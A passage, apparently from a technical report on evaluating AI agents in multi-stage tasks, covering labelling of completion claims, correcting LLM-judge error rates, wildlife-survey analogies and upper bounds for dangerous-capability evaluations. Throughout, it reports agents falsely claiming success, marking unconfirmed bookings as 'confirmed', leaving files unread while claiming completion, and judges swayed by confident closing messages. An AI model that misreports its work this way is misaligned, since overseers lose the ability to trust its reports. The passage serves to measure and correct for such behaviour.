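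2. **Time-stamp four events.** *Attainment* is the step at which the check changes from fail to pass, and *undoing* the step at which it changes back. *Declaration* is the step at which the agent first treats the stage as finished. *Return* is the first step at which it works on the stage again after a mistaken completion. The log supplies attainment and undoing automatically, and a labeller supplies the other two, always with a step number that someone else can check.

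3. **Code implicit and ambiguous declarations.** A labeller has to look for declarations in the agent's actions as well as its words. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that never confirmed a flight booking but entered the flights in a calendar as "confirmed". The calendar entries are as clear a declaration as any sentence. Running or writing a test is weaker evidence. In Gloaguen and colleagues' trials, Sonnet added a test in 69.2% of the runs in which it left the code alone, but also in 41.4% of those in which it changed it. For closing messages, *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* uses one list of phrases that claim completion and another that admit failure, and labels a message ambiguous if it matches both or neither. In a stage trial, the agent's next action settles many ambiguous cases. The evaluator should keep the rest as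 a separate category and calculate d and f with all of them counted each way.

4. **Record why the run ended.** The options are a declaration, an admission of failure, the budget, or a fault in the harness. With Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, *CodeActionBench* recorded 34 successful attempts, of which 30 ended in a correct claim and three at a budget limit. Of 41 failed attempts, 11 ended in a false claim of success and 18 at a limit. With d and f defined as in the stage model, these counts give 0.88 and 0.27. Dropping the runs that hit a limit would give 0.97 and 0.48.

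5. **Have a second person label a sample.** The two labellers should work independently, and the comparison should allow for chance. If both label 90% of steps "no event", they will agree on 82% of steps even if they label at random. An observed agreement of 91% is then only halfway from chance to perfect, a value of 0.5 on the scale called Cohen's kappa. A trial run of the labelling rules helps as well. When Wang and colleagues tried their protocol on 20 transcripts, they found 14 points at which its categories did not fit.

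A language model can label the remaining transcripts if the evaluator measures its errors against the human labels and corrects for them statistically, but it may not be the best tool. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, GPT-5 agreed with the human labels in 83.5% of cases, less often than the phrase lists did. The labelling model used by Gloaguen and colleagues found 75.0% of the behaviours that people had marked, and 80.5% of its labels were correct. Gloaguen and colleagues withheld the agents' private reasoning from the model because that reasoning had caused labelling errors.

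### A worked transcript

The invented run below begins with the web-server stage and has a limit of 12 steps. The third column comes from the hidden check.

| Step | What the agent does and sees | Server answers? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Edits the server's configuration | No | Working |
| **2** | Starts the service, which prints nothing and crashes a second later | No | Working |
| **3** | Lists the site's folders to plan the backup | No | Implicit declaration: mistaken completion |
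| **4** | Writes a backup script | No | Contaminated |
| **5** | Runs the script, which reports that the server's log is empty | No | Contaminated |
| **6** | Asks for the service's status and reads "failed" | No | Return |
| **7** | Corrects the configuration and starts the service, which prints nothing | Yes | Attainment |
| **8** | Writes that the installation may be damaged and reinstalls the server | No | Undoing |
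| **9** | Restores the configuration and starts the service, which prints nothing | Yes | Attainment |
| **10** | Writes "that should have fixed it" and opens the error log | Yes | Ambiguous, settled as no declaration |
| **11** | Requests the page, sees it and writes that the site is live | Yes | Explicit declaration: recognised success |
| **12** | Begins to schedule the backup; the harness stops the run | Yes | Backup stage cut off by the budget |

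At step 10 the agent's wording resembles a declaration, but the agent is still examining the server, so the labeller waits. The stage has two visits, one ending in a mistaken completion and the other in a recognised success, with one return between them.

The chain model counts each step as a move from the state in which the agent began it. Of the agent's five steps from the working state, two left it there, two attained the stage and one was a mistaken completion. Of its three steps from the attained state, one undid the work, one changed nothing and one was a recognition. In the contaminated state, it stayed twice and returned once. One run provides too little data to estimate the probabilities of these moves well, but the evaluator can estimate them by adding up the counts over many runs.

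The halt, correct-declaration and final-state designs would all have ended this trial at step 3 and scored it as a failure. Under the refusal design, the agent would have learned at step 3 that the server was down, three steps earlier than it did here.

### Transcripts without a record of the world

Now suppose nobody ran the hidden check, so the third column is missing. Steps 2, 7 and 9 look the same, since each ends with a start command that prints nothing. A labeller can tell from step 6 that the service had failed, but not whether it was already down when the agent moved on at step 3 or crashed later. The reinstallation at step 8 looks like a sensible repair, so the labeller does not record the missed success at step 7, and the estimate of u is zero.

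A success that the agent never notices often leaves no trace in its transcript, so the run looks like a failure and the estimate of d is too high. A false declaration that nothing later contradicts looks like a recognised success, so the estimate of f is too low. Careful reading can recover some of these cases. In *RUIBench*, a fresh model that saw only the final camera images the agent had already received recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of those by Codex, another coding agent.

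Final reports alone are worse evidence than full transcripts. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents had to review sets of files and left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, agents claimed to have finished or did not mention the gap in 59% to 96% of the incomplete reviews. The record of opened files revealed the omissions, but even that record can't show whether a server was answering at a particular moment.

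If the machine still exists, checking its final state shows whether the run ended with the stage attained, but not when the agent attained it. The evaluator can sometimes recover the timing by replaying the recorded commands on a fresh machine and running the hidden checks after each one. Li and colleagues rebuilt their system-administration states, including running programs, by replaying commands. For labelling, the replayed outputs should match the recorded ones at every step. A run that depended on the time of day or an outside service may not replay faithfully, in which case its missing world states should stay marked as unknown.

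## Estimating the probabilities from imperfect labels

When the harness logs the state of the world at every step, estimating the chain's probabilities is mostly counting. When the only labels come from a fallible grader or the agent's own declarations, very different agents can produce the same counts.

### Counting moves over opportunities

Each step probability is the number of times a move happened divided by the number of steps on which it could have happened. Suppose an evaluator labels 55 trials of the web-server stage, each lasting until the agent declares or the run ends.

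| Step begins in | No change | Changes state | Agent declares | Run ends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Working** | 340 | 40 (attained) | 12 (mistaken completion) | 8 (plain failure) | 400 |
| **Attained** | 60 | 5 (undone) | 30 (recognised success) | 5 (unrecognised success) | 100 |

The first row gives a = 40/400 = 0.10, m = 0.03 and g = 0.02, and the second gives r = 0.30, u = 0.05 and h = 0.05. These are the values of the running example. Of the 20 trials that ended with the server down, 12 ended in a declaration, so f is 0.6. Of the 35 that ended with the server up, 30 ended in a declaration, so d is 0.857 with end-of-stage grading. Recognised success occurred in 30 of the 55 trials, or 0.545.

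The fitted chain also gives 0.545, and would even if the agent's steps were nothing like a Markov chain. When all trials run to their end, every entry into a state has a matching exit, so the fitted probabilities always reproduce the observed shares of outcomes. The agreement is therefore not evidence that the chain is right, and using the chain does not make this estimate more precise. An evaluator needs the chain to estimate how the figure would change with a different budget or with repair added.

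To estimate uncertainty, *Measuring the Unmeasurable* adds one imaginary observation to each possible outcome in a row. The result is a Dirichlet posterior, a distribution over sets of probabilities that sum to 1, in which each probability follows a beta distribution. For f this is Beta(13, 9), with a 95% interval from 0.38 to 0.78, and for d it is Beta(31, 6), with a 95% interval from 0.71 to 0.94. Drawing both rows many times and applying the formula for recognised success to each draw gives an interval of roughly 0.39 to 0.64. Its centre is 0.52, slightly below the observed share, because the imaginary observations still affect the estimate with 55 trials.

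These intervals treat the 500 steps as independent, but the same agent habits and misunderstandings can affect many steps within a run. Suppose all five undoings came from one run in which the agent kept reinstalling the server. The beta interval for u would still be 0.02 to 0.11. A bootstrap by run, which draws 55 whole runs with replacement and recounts, would omit that run from 36% of resamples and estimate u as zero in those. The bootstrap better reflects the uncertainty here, but it fails when an event never occurred. If no trial attained the stage, no resample does either, and the interval shrinks to a single point at zero. In that case the evaluator should use a beta posterior with runs, not steps, as the observations.

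The evaluator must decide how to treat runs that hit the step limit. Suppose the limit ended five of the eight plain failures and all five unrecognised successes. If the complete task has the same limit, these outcomes count and the table needs no change. If the limit exists only in the trial, the evaluator can count the steps of those runs but not their endings, as *Measuring the Unmeasurable* does with runs cut short. The estimate for recognised success then rises from 0.545 to 0.70. This estimate assumes that the interrupted runs would have continued like the others, which is optimistic if slow runs tend to do worse.

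### What declarations alone cannot reveal

Now suppose the evaluator has only the agent's declarations. In the single-attempt model, where s is the chance that an attempt succeeds, the agent declares at the rate

**sd + (1 − s)f**

With s = 0.2, d = 0.8 and f = 0.1, the declaration rate sd + (1 − s)f is 0.16 + 0.08 = 0.24. An agent with s = 0.24, d = 1 and f = 0 has the same rate, but its declarations are always right. Any attainment rate s is compatible with any observed declaration rate q, because setting both d and f to q gives sq + (1 − s)q = q. A rate of 0.24 could therefore come from an agent that never succeeds, or from one that always succeeds but detects only 24% of its successes. Statisticians call such a model *unidentified*. Running more trials makes the estimate of q more precise but doesn't help determine which values of s, d and f produced it.

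An evaluator who checks only the declared runs learns that 16% of all runs were correct declarations and 8% were false ones, but not how many of the silent 76% succeeded. The attainment rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.92. This uncertainty is a serious problem when the evaluator needs an upper bound on a capability that can cause harm whether or not the agent notices it has succeeded.

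Ecologists meet this problem when their records contain only sightings. *Using Temporal Replication and Partial Pooling to Improve Practical Identifiability* (2026) shows that if observers report animals with the same probability everywhere, a common animal that they often overlook produces the same data as a rarer one that they usually report. The data can distinguish the two cases if the reporting probability varies from place to place, but in that model this also depends on the assumed shapes of the curves for abundance and reporting probability. An evaluator would do better to check some of the runs that produced no report.

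### Lessons from wildlife surveys

Occupancy models estimate the share of sites where a species lives from repeated visits, during which an observer may or may not detect it. A site corresponds to a run, an occupied site to an attained stage, and a detection to a declaration. The usual version assumes that observers never record a species where it is absent, which sets f to zero. Even with this assumption, as *Spatial Clustering of Citizen Science Data Improves Downstream Species Distribution Models* (2024) explains, the classical model needs repeated visits to separate occupancy from detection.

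Royle and Link (2006), in *Generalized site occupancy models allowing for false positive and false negative errors*, dropped that assumption. Their model treats the number of detections at each site as coming from either an occupied or an unoccupied group, each with its own detection rate. The model has three unknowns, so it needs at least three visits per site. Two visits give only two independent equations, because the shares of sites with zero, one and two detections must sum to 1.

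However many visits there are, the data cannot show which group of sites is occupied. In Royle and Link's example, the likelihood is exactly the same whether 80% of sites are occupied, with a 70% detection rate there and a 40% false-detection rate elsewhere, or 20% are occupied, with 40% detection and 70% false detection. Royle and Link resolve this by assuming that detection is more likely where the species is present. The corresponding assumption for agents, that d exceeds f, can be false. In the simulated houses described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4 had a d of 0.84 and an f of 0.87.

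To imitate repeated visits, an evaluator could copy the machine and transcript at one moment and ask the agent several times whether the server is running. But the model assumes that the answers are independent given the true state, and repeated checks by one agent rarely are. Variation between runs is also a problem. Miller, Nichols and colleagues (2011) point out in *Improving occupancy estimation when two types of observational error occur* that the Royle–Link model can't distinguish sites where the species is hard to detect from sites where the detections are false.

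Ignoring false positives is worse, because the chance of at least one false detection grows with every visit. If a survey counts a site as occupied after any detection, its estimate of occupancy approaches 100% as visits accumulate. In Royle and Link's simulations, with five visits to each site and 60% of sites truly occupied, a false-positive rate of 5% raised the usual estimate to about 70%, and a rate of 10% raised it to between 76% and 82%. An evaluator who counts a stage as attained when any of several fallible checks passes it makes the same error.

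Miller and colleagues address this by including a subset of observations that are certain. For example, a surveyor may misidentify a frog heard at a distance, but not one held in the hand. The certain method can be used at only some of the sites, provided that those sites are representative. If it is used only once at each of them, the uncertain method must be used at least twice. In an experiment with broadcast frog calls, where the true state of every site was known, the usual model overestimated occupancy by nearly 80%. Treating a small portion of the true detections as certain made the estimates highly accurate.

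For an agent, the method that gives certain results is a hidden check of the server. If s = 0.2, d = 0.8 and f = 0.1, an evaluator who runs this check on 50 representative trials should find about ten attained stages, eight of them declared, and four false declarations among the other 40. The rival explanation has f = 0, so a single false declaration would rule it out.

The choice of which labels to check can matter as much as the choice of model. Katsis, Rhinehart and colleagues (2025), in *A comparison of statistical methods for deriving occupancy estimates*, used a machine classifier to find howler monkeys in recordings from 58 sites in Belize. Extensive listening confirmed monkeys at 55% of the sites. One of Miller and colleagues' models, run with a very low classifier threshold, estimated that 97% of sites were occupied when people had verified the ten highest-scoring recordings per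 site, and 16% when they had verified ten random ones. The other models were less sensitive to this choice. The simplest accurate method was to verify the top-scoring recordings and put only confirmed calls into the usual occupancy model, which works because one confirmed call is enough to show that monkeys were at a site.

An agent can also be right by accident. *A classification‐occupancy model based on automatically identified species data* allows for a false detection at a site where the species is present, for instance when the classifier responds to some other sound. If an agent properly recognises a running server 75% of the time and declares success on bad evidence in 20% of the remaining cases, its d is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.80. Training it to stop making unsupported declarations would lower f, but also lower d to 0.75.

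### Correcting for a fallible grader

When no script can check a stage, evaluators often use a language model as a judge. Let θ be the true attainment rate. The judge's *sensitivity* is the chance that it passes an attained stage, and its *specificity* is the chance that it fails an unattained one. The judge therefore passes runs at the rate

**observed = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)**

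This is the declaration equation again, with the judge's error rates in place of the agent's. The difference is that an evaluator can measure the judge's error rates on runs whose true state people have checked, and then solve for θ:

**θ = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85 and passes 30% of runs, the attainment rate θ is 0.15/0.75 = 0.20, so the raw score overstates it by 50%. As a check, a θ of 0.20 gives a pass rate of 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.30.

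Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives an interval for the corrected rate that includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. The correction's denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. The correction divides any error in the observed rate or the specificity by J, so the error is larger when the judge is weak.

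Suppose the judge in the example grades 400 runs, and people check another 100, of which 80 failed and 20 succeeded. The standard error of the corrected rate is 0.055. Uncertainty about specificity accounts for more than half of the variance, because most runs are failures and a small change in how often the judge passes them changes the total a lot. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the labels gives about 74 failures and 26 successes per 100 in this case.

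*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds a one-sided test from the same quantities to certify that a model's failure rate is below a limit. The test applies equally to a success rate. In this example, the evaluator can conclude at the 5% level that θ is below 0.30 only if the judge passes fewer than 30.6% of runs. Treating the judge's error rates as exactly known would raise that threshold to 33.5% and make certification too easy. The test uses a normal approximation, so it is unsafe with only a few labelled successes or errors.

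### Rare successes

The correction is unreliable when the true success rate is near zero, which is where it matters most in a dangerous-capability evaluation. With a specificity of 0.85, the judge passes 15% of runs even if the agent never succeeds, and a true success rate of 1% raises this only to 15.75%. If the specificity is estimated from 80 labelled failures, its uncertainty is enough to shift the corrected rate by about five percentage points. Reducing that to half a point would take about 9,000 labelled failures. The estimate can also be negative. If the agent never succeeds but the labels put the specificity at 0.82, the formula gives −0.04. If software truncates this to zero, the result looks like proof that the agent is incapable, but it only reflects an error in the estimated specificity.

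A more specific judge helps, but confirming high specificity takes many labelled failures. If a judge passes none of 50 labelled failures, its false-pass rate could still be nearly 6%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 labelled failures, again with none passed.

Checking every run that the judge passes usually takes less work. In 1,000 runs with a true success rate of 1%, the judge passes about 158, of which nine are real successes. After people remove the false passes, the evaluator divides nine by the judge's sensitivity of 0.90 to account for missed successes, which gives an estimate of ten. *Improving geographically extensive acoustic survey designs for modeling species occurrence* describes the ecological counterpart, in which people remove all misidentifications before fitting the model. It also finds that when people can confirm only some records, confirming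 more sites generally gives more precision than confirming more visits within a site. By analogy, an evaluator with limited time should check more runs rather than more steps of the same run.

### Audited subsamples

If people check a random subsample of the runs being evaluated, the evaluator doesn't have to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity. *Prediction-powered inference* takes the judge's average over the unchecked runs and subtracts its average error on the checked ones. If the judge passes 30% of the unchecked runs and overstates success by ten percentage points in the subsample, the estimate is 20%.

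A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human labels and gives the judge a weight, λ:

**θ = human average + λ × (judge's average on unchecked runs − judge's average on checked runs)**

The weight that minimises the variance depends on how closely the judge's verdicts track the truth. If the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, the weight is zero and the estimate is the average of the human labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for pass-or-fail labels, the best-tuned PPI++ is as precise in large samples as any well-behaved estimator can be. The paper's variance formulas give the following results for the example with 400 unchecked and 100 checked runs.

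| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| **Rogan–Gladen correction** | 0.055 |
| **Prediction-powered inference** | 0.043 |
| **The 100 human labels alone** | 0.040 |
| **PPI++ with the best weight** | 0.032 |

In this example, an evaluator who used either of the first two methods would have done better to ignore the judge. Real judges can be worse than this one. Chen, Lu and colleagues found that, on human preferences between chatbot answers, 90% intervals from the Rogan–Gladen correction were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, out of a possible 1, while PPI++ intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide.

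PPI++ is the better choice only if the checked runs are a random sample of the runs being evaluated. Evaluators often reuse an old labelled set or build one with equal numbers of successes and failures. On a half-and-half set, the judge in the example overstates success by only 2.5 points, because its missed successes partly cancel its false passes. Plain prediction-powered inference would then give 27.5% instead of 20%. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid when the proportion of successes differs between the two sets of runs, as long as the judge's two error rates are the same in both.

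### When the agent's claim sways the judge

The error rates carry over only if they depend solely on the true outcome. Judges that read transcripts violate this condition. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, runs with confident completion language scored 0.27 to 0.36 points higher for completion, regardless of the actual outcome. Grading errors are then linked to declarations, which matters for d and f because they compare outcomes between declared and undeclared runs.

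Take 100 attempts with s = 0.2, d = 0.8 and f = 0.1, and a judge that an agent's claim can sway.

| | Attained | Judge passes | Not attained | Judge passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Declared** | 16 | 95% | 8 | 50% |
| **Not declared** | 4 | 60% | 72 | 5% |

Over all runs, the judge's sensitivity is 0.88 and its specificity is 0.905. The judge passes 25.2% of runs, and correcting with these overall rates gives the right attainment rate, 0.20. The same correction is badly wrong within the declared and undeclared groups. The judge passes 80% of the declared runs, which the overall rates correct to 90%, or 21.5 attained stages instead of the true 16. For the undeclared runs, the corrected number is −1.5 instead of 4. The evaluator would conclude that the agent never misses a success and that f is 0.03.

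Even the estimated attainment rate becomes inaccurate if the agent's behavior changes. Suppose a new prompt raises f to 0.5 and changes nothing else. The judge now passes 39.6% of runs, and the old correction gives an attainment rate of 0.38. The estimate has almost doubled only because the agent claims success more often.

Estimating the judge's error rates separately for declared and undeclared runs corrects this problem. For declared runs, the calculation is (0.80 + 0.50 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.50 − 1), or 0.667, which gives the correct 16 stages. For undeclared runs, it is (0.079 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.60 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.053, which gives the correct 4 stages.

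It is hard to find enough labelled runs of each kind. A random audit of 100 runs would contain about four unrecognised successes, too few to measure a sensitivity. The evaluator can check some kinds of run more often and correct for this with weights. For example, people might check every undeclared run that the judge passes and one in ten of those it fails, counting each checked run in the second group ten times. Chen, Lu and colleagues extend their estimator to judges whose errors vary with the input, and this extension includes such weights. Trials that start from a finished stage can supply more unrecognised successes, although the judge may be more or less accurate on those transcripts than on ordinary ones.

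*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows on real data that assuming shared error rates can reverse the ranking of two models. Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 answered biology questions, and Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. The correction with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but made the interval too wide to be useful. Fiedler recommends reporting J and its uncertainty for each group, and weakening the claim when J is low or differs between groups. Similar values of J are only weak evidence that the shared correction is safe. On mathematics questions, the difference in J could have been due to chance, but the shared correction still found a clear gap between two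 models that were almost equally accurate.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* tried hiding the agent's closing message from the judge, among other prompts, with little success. Adding judges helps less than their number suggests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a finding that nine leading models provide about as much information as two independent votes. It also reports a verifier whose specificity fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the model it graded grew stronger. At a sensitivity of 0.90, that drop would lower J from 0.58 to 0.07, so an evaluator can't assume that a calibration done on one agent holds for a stronger one.

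### Misclassified states

Fitting the step-by-step chain requires a label for every step, and errors in these labels do more harm than errors in final outcomes. Suppose a judge mislabels 5% of the steps in the count table at random, swapping "working" and "attained". Each isolated error looks like two moves, out of a state and back. On average, the apparent value of a rises from 0.10 to 0.14, and that of u, the probability that the agent breaks its own server, rises from 0.05 to 0.21, about four times its true value.

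A *hidden Markov model* avoids this by separating the true state from its label. The true state follows the chain, and each state has its own labeling error rates. For each possible current state, the calculation tracks the joint probability of that state and the labels seen so far. At each step, it multiplies by the transition probabilities and then by the probability of the new label.

Suppose the agent starts in the working state and the next two labels are "attained" and "working". The probability that the server was down throughout and only the first label was wrong is 0.85 × 0.05 × 0.85 × 0.95, or 0.034. The probability that the agent attained the stage and then undid it, and both labels were correct, is 0.10 × 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0045. With the two remaining histories included, the chance that the server was never up is 82%, whereas simply counting the labels would have given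 one attainment and one undoing.

*Determining Occurrence Dynamics when False Positives Occur* uses this structure to estimate the range of wolves from public surveys. Each site's true state changes between seasons by a Markov process, and observers' detections are a mixture of certain and uncertain ones. Certain detections matter for agents too, because without them the model can have the same ambiguity over which hidden state is which. Checking the machine at the end of each run provides one certain label. The model also assumes that errors on successive steps are independent. If a judge misreads a log at step 7 and repeats the mistake until step 12, the model will treat the consistent labels as a real state. Recording the environment's actual state at every step usually takes less work than correcting such labels afterwards.

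### Pooling across stages

Trials are expensive, so evaluators may want to combine data from several stages. This is risky for d because completion is more obvious in some stages than in others. For InternVL3.5-38B in the simulated houses, pooling the data for finding an object (d = 0.73) and clicking on one (d = 0.20) gives d = 0.41, which is far from both.

Pooling attainment rates can make the estimated product too high or too low. Suppose three stages have success rates of 0.9 and the fourth 0.1, for a true product of 0.073. With equal numbers of trials, the pooled rate is 0.7 and its fourth power is 0.24. Pooling never underestimates the product when trials are equal, because the average of the rates, raised to the power of the number of stages, is never below their product. But evaluators tend to run more trials where agents fail. With ten trials on each easy stage and 100 on the hard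 one, the pooled rate falls to 37/130, and its fourth power is 0.0066, about one-eleventh of the true product.

With a separate success rate for each milestone, the forty failures on "Implement paper" gave an expected chance of about 1 in 21,000. If the evaluator pools the failures by assuming that all four stages share a single unknown rate, the expected chance falls to about 1 in 149,000, a sevenfold difference due entirely to that assumption.

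*Partial pooling* pulls each stage's estimate towards the group average, most strongly where the stage has little data. Suppose an agent recognised 18 of 20 successes in each of three stages but only 1 of 4 in a fourth. Giving the overall rate of 0.86 the weight of eight observations moves the fourth estimate from 0.25 to 0.66. If the fourth stage is the only one that finishes silently, the raw 0.25 may well be more accurate. The evaluator should therefore pool d only among stages with similar feedback, and pool a grader's error rates only where the same grader reads the same kind of evidence.

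## Whether leaving recognition out makes an upper bound too high or too low

Since d is at most 1, the product of the stage rates without d is still an upper bound on the agent's chance of success if each rate covers everything the agent might do in a complete run. Trials often measure something lower, and the product without d can then fall below the true probability.

### When the simple product is safe

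Suppose a task has n stages, the agent must attain all of them to succeed, and it can attain each one only after the one before. Let q₁ be at least as large as the chance that the agent ever attains stage 1. For each later stage i, let qᵢ be at least as large as the chance that the agent ever attains stage i, whatever happened up to the moment it attained the previous stage. Then

**P(success) ≤ q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ**

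The proof goes through the stages in order. The agent attains stage 1 with probability at most q₁. Runs that attain stage 1 can have different histories, but after each history the chance of attaining stage 2 is at most q₂, so the average over histories is also at most q₂. The chance of attaining both stages is therefore at most q₁q₂. Repeating this argument for the remaining stages shows that the chance of attaining every stage is at most the full product. Success is no more likely than attaining every stage, so its probability is also at most that product.

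The proof does not depend on d. If an agent does not recognize that it succeeded in stage 1 and stalls, its chance of completing stage 2 is zero, which is below q₂. Requiring a declaration for success also rules out some runs and adds none. Leaving d out therefore makes the upper bound too high. In the running example without repair, the simple product is 0.198 and the true value is 0.103.

However, the condition on qᵢ has to cover attainments that come after a detour, such as a return from a later stage. It also has to hold after the most favourable history, not just on average over histories.

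### Repeated attempts and resets

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove a similar result for an agent with a fixed budget of attempts, where each attempt is one try at one milestone. They assume three things:

- A success moves the agent forward by exactly one milestone, and a failure sends it back to its latest checkpoint. It can't skip milestones or take another route.
- Every attempt uses one unit of the budget, and the agent may stop at any time.
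- After every possible history, the next attempt succeeds with at most the probability that applies in trials from prepared starts.

Under these conditions, the agent's chance of finishing is at most that of a simple chain whose attempts succeed independently with exactly those probabilities. The proof works backwards from the last attempt. Being further along is never worse for the chain, so lowering the success probability of one attempt cannot raise the chance of finishing. The bound still holds if the agent learns, remembers or takes advice from a user, provided that none of this raises a success probability above its cap. The third condition includes the untested transport assumption described earlier.

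The bound depends heavily on how much progress a failure erases. If every milestone has a small success probability p and every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the chance of finishing k milestones within B attempts is about Bpᵏ. If the agent keeps all its progress, the chance is about (Bp)ᵏ/k!. With four milestones, doubling B doubles the chance under full reset and multiplies it by 16 if the agent keeps its progress. To show, at 97.5% confidence, that an agent with a million attempts has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of finishing all four, an evaluator would need about 1,200 failed trials under full reset and about 16 million if progress is kept.

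Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues start from the published record of ten failures at each of four milestones and find which success rates are compatible with those forty failures. The four rates can't all be high, and their product is largest when each is 0.088. The researchers then count the places in a series of attempts where four successes in a row could start. With a 1% limit on the risk, this gives a budget of 169 attempts under full reset. The count slightly overstates the risk, because a new pass can start only where the previous one ended. A computer search that allows for this raises the budget to the 185 attempts mentioned earlier.

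In this framework, an agent that returns to repair a mistaken completion is making another attempt at the stage. The simple product is the special case that allows only one attempt per stage, so none can fail. With the forty failures, that case gives an upper bound of about 1 in 16,600. If the agent can fail once, keep its progress and retry that stage, the bound is p⁴(5 − 4p) with p = 0.088, or about 1 in 3,600. This is 4.6 times as high because the extra attempt could come at any of the four stages.

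### Causes shared between stages

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also show why a cap on the average success rate is not enough. Suppose a hidden condition holds in a fraction r of runs. When it holds, every attempt succeeds, and otherwise every attempt fails. Two milestones tested separately each have a success rate of r, so multiplying the rates gives r². But an agent that passes the first milestone is certain to pass the second, so the true probability of passing both is r. With r = 0.1, the product is a tenth of the true probability.

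An agent's choice of tools could have this effect if one tool works throughout the task and another fails throughout. An evaluator who can identify the cause can multiply the stage rates within each kind of run and then average the products. In the example, this gives r.

If the cause is unknown, the trials support a much weaker claim. The same problem arises when engineers test a system's components separately. Bishop and Povyakalo's *Optimising the reliability that can be claimed for a software-based system* (2022) uses a conservative bound that depends on the smallest total number of tests in any cutset, a set of components whose joint failure makes the system fail. If the system fails only when every component fails, that total includes all the tests, and testing components separately gives no advantage over testing the whole system. Passing every milestone has the same structure, with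 each passed milestone corresponding to a failed component. Without the condition on histories, the forty failed trials give a limit of about 1 in 11 instead of 1 in 16,600.

### False declarations that end a trial

When a stage trial ends because the agent falsely declares the stage complete, the measured success rate leaves out cases where the agent could have gone back in a complete run, fixed its mistake and succeeded.

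If A is the attainment rate, the earlier formula for recognised success with repair becomes Ad/(1 − Mc), where M is the probability of mistaken completion and c the return probability. This exceeds A when d is greater than 1 − Mc, or

**Mc > 1 − d**

The left side is the share of stage visits that end in a mistake the agent later returns to, and the right side is the share of attained stages the agent fails to recognise. In the running example, M is 0.218 and 1 − d is 0.182, so the simple product is too low for one stage when c is above 0.83.

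For the four-stage chain, the threshold is about 0.89. It is higher because the agent can't return to the last stage, and because the simple product uses 0.667 for that stage, although the agent has attained it by the time it leaves in only 0.636 of runs. If the agent must also declare the last stage finished, the simple product stays above the true value even at c = 1.

If the evaluator grades each stage at its end, the rate is 0.636 and d is 0.857. This lowers the threshold to 0.65, and a c above that makes the product too low, both for one stage and for all four. The threshold also falls if agents move on without noticing their success. With halted trials, the one-stage threshold falls from 0.83 to 0.52 if half of the unrecognised successes lead into the next stage.

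Real agents can have much lower thresholds than the running example. The next table applies the condition to Chen and colleagues' counts for simulated houses, treating each episode as one stage.

| Model | M | 1 − d | Product too low when c exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 0.225 | 0.023 | 0.10 |
| **Doubao-Seed-1.8** | 0.353 | 0.082 | 0.23 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 0.650 | 0.163 | 0.25 |
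| **GPT-5.4** | 0.302 | 0.154 | 0.51 |
| **Qwen3.6-27B** | 0.165 | 0.191 | Never |
| **Qwen3-VL-32B** | 0.153 | 0.518 | Never |
| **InternVL3.5-38B** | 0.049 | 0.564 | Never |

The product is most likely to be too low for agents that rarely miss a success but often claim one falsely. For the last three models, missed successes outweigh any possible gain from repair. If c were 0.305, the recovery rate Rahman and colleagues measured for mistakes of all kinds, the product would be too low for the first three models, but only by 3% to 5% per stage. The error grows quickly with c. The formula also assumes that a returning agent is as likely to succeed as a new one. This probably overstates Claude Sonnet 4's chances, because its pass rate hardly rose when feedback kept it working longer.

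### How high the return probability can be

A reliable outside check can bring c close to 1. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski, 2026) tested seven models on copying a file to a named storage site and confirming that it had arrived. Without a check on their reports, they succeeded within 30 seconds in 33 of 56 runs. In another 56 runs, a separate program monitored the storage site, withheld any report of completion until the file was there, and started a recovery procedure if it was not. All 56 of these runs succeeded, 29 of them after a failed first attempt. If four stages behaved like this, the simple product from the unchecked runs would be 0.589⁴, or 0.12, although the checked agents would nearly always finish the task.

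Some of that improvement came from extra time, since 13 of the 29 recoveries needed only a later check. The other 16 needed the agent to act again. The recovery procedure also gave the agent the correct identifier of the storage site, which some models had got wrong. An agent that only encounters an error in a later stage gets less help than this procedure provided.

A check without access to the right answer can leave c near zero. *StateAct* (2026) describes software for desktop tasks in which a language model inspects the result before the agent can finish. In tests with Claude Opus 4.8, this check rejected only eight of 76 imperfect results in its final verdict. It sent agents back to work in 28 tasks, and six of those ended in success, so it led to the repair of at most six of roughly 80 wrong results. The check could detect a missing file or a wrong format, but it usually used the same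 source and the same reading of the instructions as the agent, and so arrived at the same wrong value.

An evaluator who knows only that later stages provide "some feedback" therefore can't tell whether c is 0.07 or 1. An upper bound should use stage rates that keep it valid for either value.

### Restoring a safe stage rate

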